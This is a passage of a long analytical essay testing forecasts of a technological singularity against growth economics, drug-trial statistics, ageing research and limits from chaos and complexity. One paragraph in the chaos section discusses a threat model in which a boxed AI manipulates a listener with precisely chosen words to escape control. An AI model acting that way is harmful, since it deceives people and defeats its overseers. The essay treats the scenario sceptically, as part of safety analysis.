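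In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues argued that ideas are getting harder to find. They calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Thorstad's eighteen-fold figure for chip research comes from the same study. The number of human researchers cannot double forever, but the number of artificial researchers could easily grow faster than the required 5.5% a year if there were enough laboratories and chips for them.

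### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much scarce inputs would slow economic growth. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch brings no immediate gain because the two cost the same. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in every sector studied. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had improved as fast as they did.

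These results depend on a very rough measurement. No one has historical records of which tasks firms automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated over the years. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead in the private sector shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. These figures come from the March draft, in which Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers might change. They issued a later version in November.

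Their best-known calculation uses the same ceiling as the table. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Intellectual work that people could do remotely at a computer makes up about a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 18%.

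The 18% is probably too low as a long-run estimate, because the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to this kind of work. If everyone who did it moved to physical work and did that equally well, the same formula gives a rise in output of about 48%. In practice, very few lawyers could immediately become competent electricians. A 48% rise is also still far from a singularity, although new factories and inventions would add to it.

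Jones and Tonetti then assume that automation produces ideas and that ideas produce more automation. If machines improve at the pace typical of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income cannot be taken literally, but growth in the decades before it would still be extraordinary.

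One number captures the difference in pace between these two futures. Jones and Tonetti define a measure of feedback, Φ, that works much like the exponent r in the equation for self-improving AI. It decides the outcome in their central case, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then explodes if Φ is above one and settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes even when Φ is below one, and if some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows. Φ is roughly

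Φ = (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%,

where x is the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Φ passes one when x passes about 1.75% a year. By ChatGPT's estimates, the share of tasks left to people in US private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, which is 1.7% a year. History has therefore been almost exactly at the threshold, and the measurement is far too rough to show on which side. Even if Φ were slightly above one, the explosion could be centuries away, but AI needs to speed up automation only moderately to bring it much closer.

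*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes faster scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's intellectual work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five intellectual workers is unemployed. One year of that growth almost equals the 18% gain from automating all intellectual work with nothing else changing. The paper's scenarios allow far more adjustment, because displaced workers look for other jobs and AI also contributes to innovation. In a milder scenario, which matches what the median American adult expects, output is 8% higher by 2030.

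The Anthropic Institute published that paper. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since June 30, 2026, according to a disclosure with the Chinese translation of his survey article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026). The weak-links draft came out three months before he took the job. In the original article, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he still expects large gains only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, a slower forecast than Anthropic's chief executive has made.

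Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference to the values they entered into the same equation.

### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the opposing case in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year, and thought it plausible this century.

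Davidson started from the long history that Hanson had mentioned. For thousands of years, more people produced more ideas, which led to more food and then to more people, so growth gradually accelerated. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children and more output no longer produced more workers. If machines could do everything workers do, companies could again turn output into more workers by building machines, much faster than people raise children.

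Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument in 2023. They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and slow automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident about it. They were least certain about how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would matter.

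In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think it probably won't, but they agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule it out. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because somebody has to operate it. A farm with ten tractors and one driver gains nothing from an eleventh tractor. If the tractors drive themselves, and other machines build and repair them, these diminishing returns largely disappear.

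Growth then depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves. If an economy reinvests a fraction i of its output, its machines cost v years' worth of output, and a fraction d of them wears out every year, the stock of machines grows at

i/v − d.

For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti assume that 20% of output is reinvested, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that it depreciates by 5% a year. At those values, a fully automated economy would grow by 3% a year, no faster than today's economy. To grow by 30% a year while reinvesting half of its output, it would need machines that produce output worth their own cost in about 17 months. Explosive growth therefore requires, in addition to replacing workers, machines that are cheap or very productive, or owners who reinvest far more than people do now.

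### Robots that build robots

In 2025, Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought estimated how fast such machines could multiply. They called the process an industrial explosion and divided it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers step by step, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. They estimated that the robots and factories could double about once a year with present physical technology. In the third, nanotechnology might produce machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. They based the fastest rates partly on living things, which already reproduce that quickly, and partly on the tendency of manufacturers to get faster and cheaper as they gain experience.

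If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become a billion in ten years. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the same growth would take about four and a half years, and the next doubling would take a little over a month.

Existing mines could supply the first decade of an industrial explosion, at least for common metals, but not the second. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms and were mostly steel, a billion of them would need about 70 million tonnes, less than 4% of the steel the world makes in a year. Doubling the number of robots ten more times would take about 37 years' worth of steel at today's rate of production. Robots also need chips, motors and special magnets, which would run short much sooner, and factories weigh far more than the robots inside them.

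A new mine usually takes more than ten years to open, counting exploration, permits, finance and construction. If the number of robots doubled every year, their demand for minerals would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Robots could dig faster and work at night, and an AI could plan the mine in an afternoon, but for supply to keep up, robots and AI would have to shorten the whole process, including permits and finance.

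Construction is similarly limited because builders normally allow concrete about four weeks to reach its full design strength. That hardly matters if a factory takes a year to copy itself, but it makes a doubling time of a few days impossible without different materials or methods. Experience also does not always make an industry more productive. Construction productivity in the United States has fallen since about 1970, even though companies have kept building and have had access to better machines and computers.

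Permits are in principle the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because a government can change its rules in a day. Governments that feared falling behind a rival might do so, or might offer empty desert where few rules apply. But people living near a rapidly multiplying robot industry would have strong reasons to oppose it. The case for an industrial explosion is therefore partly a political forecast, so it is much more uncertain than the arithmetic of doubling.

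The estimate of a one-year doubling time supports a position between the weak and moderate forms of the premise. An economy that doubled every year would grow far faster than any in history, but its machines would still take decades to build a Dyson sphere. A doubling time of days would support the moderate form, but it depends on nanotechnology that nobody had built by 2026.

### What the two camps disagree about

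Technologists often predict far higher growth than economists do. Moll and Imas list Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15% a year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% or more, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's advice to plan for an economy that doubles in a year. Moll and Imas recommend first considering how much richer people would become. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which most people would find remarkable. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

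Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5% is a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years, because double-digit growth requires several things to happen together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, because companies need buyers before they will invest. AI also has to speed up research without causing cyberattacks that destroy much of what the economy produces.

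The main disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over the last tasks, rather than about theory. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines take over every task soon enough, and Davidson argues that it won't if some essential task still needs people. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but assumes earlier automation, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented.

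Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the gap to how seriously each side takes weak links. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different assumptions about how the world changes.

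Growth in output as economists measure it also differs from growth in physical power. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for decades include rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If robots cannot do wiring, they will need help to build factories, and an industrial explosion would be slow. But the explosion could continue even if robots cannot run a kindergarten. Parents would spend more of their income on teachers, robots would become cheap, and measured growth might stay modest while the number of robots doubled every year. Low forecasts of economic growth are therefore weaker evidence against the moderate form of the premise than they first appear, because the premise concerns what machines can do to the physical world.

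Better data could narrow the disagreement. Workplace surveys could replace ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly the share of tasks left to people is shrinking, and show whether the rate is now well above 1.75% a year. Data on how spending on AI changes as its price falls would show which side of Quiggin's knife-edge the economy is on. For robots, the most useful figures would be how long a factory takes to produce output worth its own cost, and how many of the parts in its robots still need human work. Records of how long new mines and power lines take when AI plans them and robots build them would directly test the claimed physical bottlenecks.

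Growth statistics alone may not show soon enough whether an explosion is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines improve at the pace of ordinary business, economies that end in an explosion and those that end in stagnation follow almost identical paths for 75 years. A very fast explosion would be easier to see. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth of 15% or more in any of those years would be a far greater acceleration than weak links should allow. But if they win, they will have refuted only the earliest predictions, since a robot industry that began doubling in 2032 would hardly have affected the figures by 2033.

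## Biology, medicine and ageing, 2005 to 2026

Many singularitarians care more about escaping disease and old age than about economic growth. Medicine is also a good test of the premise, because futurists have put dates on their forecasts and some of those dates have passed.

### Kurzweil's dates

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to "overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow down the aging process". He also predicted that in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells would travel through the body, killing germs, correcting errors in DNA and reversing ageing.

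When the 2010s ended, heart disease and cancer were still leading causes of death, and nobody had shown that any treatment slowed ageing in people. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024), an excerpt from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil expected people to largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. Between 2005 and 2024, his forecast moved back by about 20 years. According to the book, a dollar came to buy about 11,200 times as much computing power over the same period, but that clearly wasn't enough for medicine to advance as fast as he had predicted.

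His confidence came from treating biology as an information technology. As evidence, he said sequencing HIV took 14 years and sequencing the SARS virus took 31 days. The HIV figure is wrong, since researchers published the full sequence in 1985, two years after they identified the virus. Sequencing did become much faster and cheaper, but it is only one step towards stopping a virus, and researchers still had no effective HIV vaccine four decades after they sequenced HIV.

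### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil also predicted that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. This is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) gave an early version of the idea. De Grey thought that modest success would lead to much larger advances, because people who gained a couple of decades from the first treatments would live long enough to receive better ones. Some biologists, by contrast, expected medicine to lengthen human life by 30% at most.

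Suppose someone can expect L more years and medicine adds g years of life expectancy per calendar year. If life expectancy works like a countdown, the person lives for another

L / (1 − g) years.

A person with 30 years left would live another 40 if medicine added 0.25 years to remaining life expectancy each year, and another 300 if it added 0.9. With a gain of one year per year, the remaining time would never run out, but only if medicine kept up that pace indefinitely, not just for a decade.

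Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) reports that global life expectancy at birth rose by about a quarter of a year per year during the twentieth century. This rate overstates the progress for adults, because much of the gain came from fewer children dying. If a quarter of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 52.5. Saving all the babies raises it to 70 without any adult living longer, and that gain can't be repeated.

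### The slowdown since 1990

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues (2024) analysed national death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, and for Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, which is less than a third of escape velocity. They found that only South Korea and Hong Kong had large gains, and only temporarily. Improvement had slowed elsewhere. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100.

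Gains in life expectancy get harder because an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine halved the risk at every age, an 80-year-old would face the risk that a 72-year-old faces today, and people would live about eight years longer. Raising life expectancy from 85 to 150 would take about eight halvings, which would cut death rates by more than 99%. Curing diseases one at a time is unlikely to achieve that, since demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years.

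*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) is more optimistic. Longevity is still increasing in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland, and people have passed upper limits that researchers had announced. In the 1960s, many thought death rates could hardly fall further, just before treatment of heart disease greatly improved.

Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* objects that past gains came from treating the diseases of old age, while companies are now trying to treat ageing itself, so the past trend cannot show whether the new approach will work. This is a good objection, and Olshansky and colleagues explicitly make an exception for treatments that slow biological ageing. Their data do not rule out Kurzweil's forecast, but the trend does not support it either. The case for escape velocity therefore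 depends on treatments that have not yet been shown to work in people.

### Amodei's graded forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps with each kind of task, and how soon. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratories. He expected time, data, complexity, institutions and physics to limit it, but regarded only the laws of physics as absolute.

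Even with these limits, he predicted 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He expected most of the acceleration to come from inventing tools and techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing. He estimated that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these account for more than half of progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many are also independent of one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments must follow others and many things would have to work the first time.

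CRISPR is a weaker example of what more intelligence could speed up than Amodei suggested. He said that biologists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realize they could use it for gene editing. But in the 1980s they had only noticed strange repeated DNA. They first suspected that it was part of an immune system in 2005, after they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching pieces, and they confirmed this by experiment in 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. A superintelligence could have saved most of the last five years, but probably far fewer of the first twenty.

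Amodei's medical forecasts also go further than the trends he cited. He said that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year and that a reduction of 95% or more seemed possible. At 2% a year, death rates fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall takes 148 years. He called a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, to about 75. That assumes another doubling. Economics from the Top Down calculates that if life expectancy instead keeps rising by the same number of years per century, it will pass 150 only in the mid-twenty-fourth century. Amodei acknowledged that slowing ageing differs biologically from preventing childhood deaths. He also pointed to turtles that live 200 years, which is good evidence that physics allows such lifespans but little evidence of how soon people could have them.

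Some commenters on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's essay was too cautious. They objected that he had no reason to assume AI would stay near the level of the best humans for a decade, and that nanotechnology or humanlike robots could speed up the experiments. Amodei had already written in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving but that other limits would reduce the effect.

### A drug programme with instant discovery

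Developers test a new drug first in a small group, mainly for safety (phase I), then in more patients to see whether it seems to work (phase II), and finally in hundreds or thousands to confirm that it does (phase III). OpenAI puts the time from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. For 2014 to 2018, trials averaged 89.8 months, or 7.5 years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another 9.9 months to review the results. If the total is 13.5 years, the midpoint of OpenAI's range, the research before trials takes about 5.2 years.

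An AI that did this research instantly would cut the time by 39%, to 8.3 years. But most drug candidates fail. According to industry figures for 2011 to 2020, 52% of candidates passed phase I, 28.9% of those passed phase II, 57.8% of those passed phase III, and 90.6% of those won approval. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.9% chance that a candidate entering phase I wins approval.

Suppose a company tests one candidate at a time and the three phases last 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 years. Many candidates drop out early, so each spends an average of about 3.4 years in trials and review. The expected wait for one approval is this average divided by the chance of success, 3.4/0.079, or about 43 years.

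| Assumption | Years for a drug that succeeds | Expected years to one approval, testing one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 13.5 | 109 |
| Instant research | 8.3 | 43 |
| Instant research, phase II success rate doubled | 8.3 | 25 |
| Instant research, trials half as long | 4.6 | 22 |
| Instant research, no failures | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Instant research, three phases in one year | 1.8 | 6.5 |

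A company with enough money can test 28 independent drug candidates at once, which gives it about a 90% chance that at least one will succeed within 8.3 years. Money can therefore make up for a high failure rate, but nothing in this calculation shortens the trials, so their length matters most for speed. The failure rate matters most for cost, which Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts at about $2.5 billion per approved drug. For a poorly understood disease, the failure rate also affects speed, because researchers often need to learn from one failure before they can design the next candidate.

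Drug companies have already tried increasing the number of drug candidates. *Uneven Frontiers*, by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that this number roughly doubled in a decade while approvals stayed at about 50 a year. Jack Scannell, who studies the industry's productivity, thinks the main problem is that cell cultures and animals are poor predictors of what a drug will do in people. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he warns that training AI on data from bad cell and animal models only produces wrong answers faster.

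### Whether better drugs have faster trials

Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance, so researchers must follow many patients for a long time. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of better drugs might take one year.

The statistics partly support him. Suppose half of the patients receive a drug that multiplies the rate of some event, such as a fracture, by h. To have a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a standard trial needs to record about

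42 / (ln h)² events.

To show that a drug works, a trial needs to record about 840 fractures if the drug prevents a fifth of them (h = 0.8), but only 87 if it prevents half. At 100 fractures a year, the first trial would take over eight years and the second less than one.

The COVID-19 vaccines could be tested quickly because they were highly effective and infections were so common that the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine collected 170 cases within four months. Governments also paid companies to overlap steps that they normally take in sequence. Amodei notes that approval took nine months and thinks two would have been enough.

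Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to find out. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is an example. Rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, so 83.7% of phase III trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because fractures are so rare that a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

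Teslo's distinction holds for any outcome that takes years to appear, however good the drug is. For example, a one-year trial cannot show that cancer patients stay in remission for five years. But Teslo gives too little weight to large effects, which can greatly shorten a trial when the events it measures are common and the drug acts quickly.

### Delays from biology and delays from rules

Some of the 7.5 years goes to waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and some goes to paperwork, recruitment and negotiation. Biologists can speed up some laboratory work by using an organism that grows faster. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty suggests replacing the usual gut bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. Doctors have no equivalent way to shorten the time patients take to fall ill or recover.

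Governments could remove other delays. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the national regulator. Teslo reports that patients there receive their first doses in about half the time it takes in the United States, although this figure comes from informal interviews. Speeding up final review would help less, because even if the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, the 8.3 years would shrink by only 10%.

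Many delays have both biological and regulatory causes. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. Biology determines whether bone density predicts fractures, but regulators decide whether to accept it as a surrogate. Researchers spent 12 years seeking that acceptance, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure, not a lack of scientific ability. An AI could have analysed the data in an afternoon if the companies that owned them had agreed to share them.

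Kurzweil hopes to avoid much of the wait. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulations will produce some key safety and efficacy data within hours. A reader replying to Teslo at Asimov Press similarly imagines a superhuman AI that builds simulations or laboratory-grown organs and could be 99% certain that a result would carry over to people.

To be 95% confident that a simulator is wrong less than 1% of the time, researchers would have to see it predict the results of about 300 human trials without a mistake. They could save time by using old trials, but only if the simulator had not been trained on those results.

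### AI-designed drugs in trials

By August 2026 no company had brought to market a drug that it described as discovered by AI, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. That month Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

The clearest early success is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing after about 18 months. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Insilico selected the molecule in early 2021 and published these results in June 2025. By then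 the steps after discovery had taken more than twice as long as discovery itself, and phase III was still to come.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by Takeda, has gone further. The company reported success in phase III trials in December 2025. Chemists designed the drug with software that combines physical simulation and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

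In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I, 21 succeeded (88%), far above the usual 52%. In phase II, 4 out of 10 succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of any improvement. The pattern fits Scannell's view, since phase I mostly tests whether a drug is safe and phase II is the first serious test of whether it treats the disease. If both rates held and success rates in the later stages didn't change, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would reach approval instead of 7.9%. That would save a lot of money, but each successful drug would still spend about as long in trials.

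Drug trials need long follow-up because early results can mislead. The company Recursion used AI to identify an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Brain scans after a year looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

Clear examples of AI shortening a trial are hard to find. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method in which a model predicts how each patient would fare without treatment, so that a trial can use fewer patients. This speeds up recruitment, but doctors still have to follow each patient for as long as before. Transformer rejects the claim that AI discovered Moderna's cancer vaccine, which made headlines in August. Machine learning contributed to the vaccine, but it was in human trials before ChatGPT appeared.

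So far, this record supports the weak form of the premise. To support the moderate form, AI would have to shorten the trials as well as the research.

### How long it takes to test a treatment for ageing

Ageing is the hardest case, because its effects take decades to appear. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, they might not know it yet. He thinks the most important missing tool is a reliable measurement of how fast a person is ageing. But to confirm that such a measurement predicts lifespan, researchers must compare it with how long people live. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to collect lifespan data at scale even for other primates.

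How long a trial takes depends on what the treatment does. Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 people aged 70, about 2% of whom would normally die each year, and the treatment repairs enough damage to halve their risk of death immediately, the equivalent of making them eight years younger. The trial would need only about 87 deaths to detect the benefit and could reach that number within a year.

A treatment that halved the speed of ageing without repairing existing damage would be much harder to detect. The treated group's risk of death would double every 16 years instead of every eight, so it would be only 4% lower than the untreated group's after one year and 20% lower after five. The same trial would need about seven years to detect this. For 50-year-olds, who die at less than a fifth of that rate, it would have to be much longer or larger. Seven years is shorter than the decades Teslo expects,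 but a trial that began in December 2026 would end in late 2033, after Kurzweil's date for escape velocity.

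## Limits on prediction and computation, 2008 to 2026

A seven-year trial would be unnecessary if a superintelligence could calculate in advance how the patients would fare. That calculation requires facts about the body that nobody has yet. Even with complete knowledge of the rules, some systems magnify tiny measurement errors until a forecast is worthless, and some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits and only conjectured others. In October 2026, AI models disproved one of the best-known of these conjectures.

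### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present doubles at roughly regular intervals. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days it is e₀ × 2^(t/D). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, which happens after

T = D × log₂(E/e₀).

This time T, the prediction horizon, grows only with the logarithm of precision, so halving the initial error always adds one doubling time, however good the instruments already are. Measurements a million times more precise add log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, doubling times. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, a millionfold improvement would add about 40 days of useful forecasts, and another 40 days would require a further millionfold improvement.

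The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. They note that forecasts have improved at a steady pace, and suspect that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder.

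### The pinball example

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts published a study of chaos, which Heninger and Johnson introduced in an essay. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the study's clearest example. It reduces the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is 5 centimetres.

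Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

d × 2L/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces. By then one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it entirely. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the game for more than 12 bounces. A superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the eighth.

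Twelve bounces is too low for a limit set by the laws of nature. Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle limits position and momentum together, and it restricts a heavy object far less than an electron. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the best possible precision is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than Heninger assumed. Because the uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce, this extra precision adds only about ten bounces, raising the limit to about 22. The correction strengthens the general argument, and vibrating atoms in the disks would spoil the forecast before that limit anyway.

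Intelligence can still be useful when a system is chaotic. People can predict that next July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given July day. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, although in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a machine to control somebody by choosing exactly the right words. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story people tell about an AI locked in a box, which says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in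 the next conversation and so starts a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. If people are chaotic in the relevant ways, the AI could not have foreseen it either.

### Steering a system that nobody can predict

An agent that cannot predict a system can sometimes control it. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly said that people would predict every stable process and control every unstable one. The remark may not be his, since it comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on weather from around 1950.

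The LessWrong post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically. Shaking it fast enough forces it to stand upright, which makes its position predictable. Heninger explains that professional pinball players also avoid chaos, by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them.

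Control works because the agent has to predict only as far as the next correction. If a player could adjust the ball after every bounce to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would be about half a millimetre at the next disk and still about half a millimetre at the hundredth. Chaos even makes control easier in one respect, because a small push has a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to redirect an old satellite to a comet with very little fuel.

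According to the same post, arguments from chaos would also imply that people could not have cured diseases or gone to the Moon, since people live among chaotic systems too. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people have, a critic would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This doesn't follow from chaos theory, and Heninger and Johnson themselves think there are undoubtedly many tasks at which machines could far surpass people.

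But control requires sensors and machinery that are in the right place and act before the error grows too large. Three quarters of a century after von Neumann's lecture, forecasts were far better, but still nobody could steer a hurricane. Controlling a system instead of predicting it avoids the shortage of information but creates a need for equipment, which somebody has to build. This fits the weak form of the premise better than the moderate one.

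### Wolpert's theorem

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved that no device can correctly predict everything about the universe that contains it. The theorem holds even if the universe has no chaos or quantum randomness and the device has unlimited computing power.

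The proof relies on the fact that a device's answers are themselves events in the universe, so a question can be about the device's own answer. A device can't correctly answer whether its answer to that same question will be "no". If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa.

Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both be infallible about each other if their questions can be set independently. Suppose the first is asked to predict whether the second will output "yes", and the second is asked to predict whether the first will output "no". If both are right, the first outputs "yes" exactly when the second does, and the second outputs "yes" exactly when the first outputs "no". The first would then have to output "yes" exactly when it outputs "no", which is impossible.

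Wolpert's result refutes the idea of an all-knowing machine, but it rules out very little in practice. A device could still predict every eclipse and every drug trial, as long as the outcome did not depend on its own forecast. It could also be right about another device nearly all the time. Few people who expect superintelligence rely on its being all-knowing.

### The argument from computational complexity

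Some problems take too long to solve even without chaos or missing data. In 3-SAT, each variable can be true or false, and each condition requires at least one of up to three named variables to have a stated value. The task is to determine whether any combination of values meets every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. If a computer checks every combination, making it a million times faster lets it handle only 20 more variables in the same time. The number of variables it can handle grows with the logarithm of its speed, and a similar logarithmic relationship limits weather forecasts.

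3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. It is among the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for 3-SAT would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. A method is fast if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³. The P versus NP question is whether a fast method for 3-SAT exists, and most specialists believe that none does.

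The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used this kind of hardness to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI.

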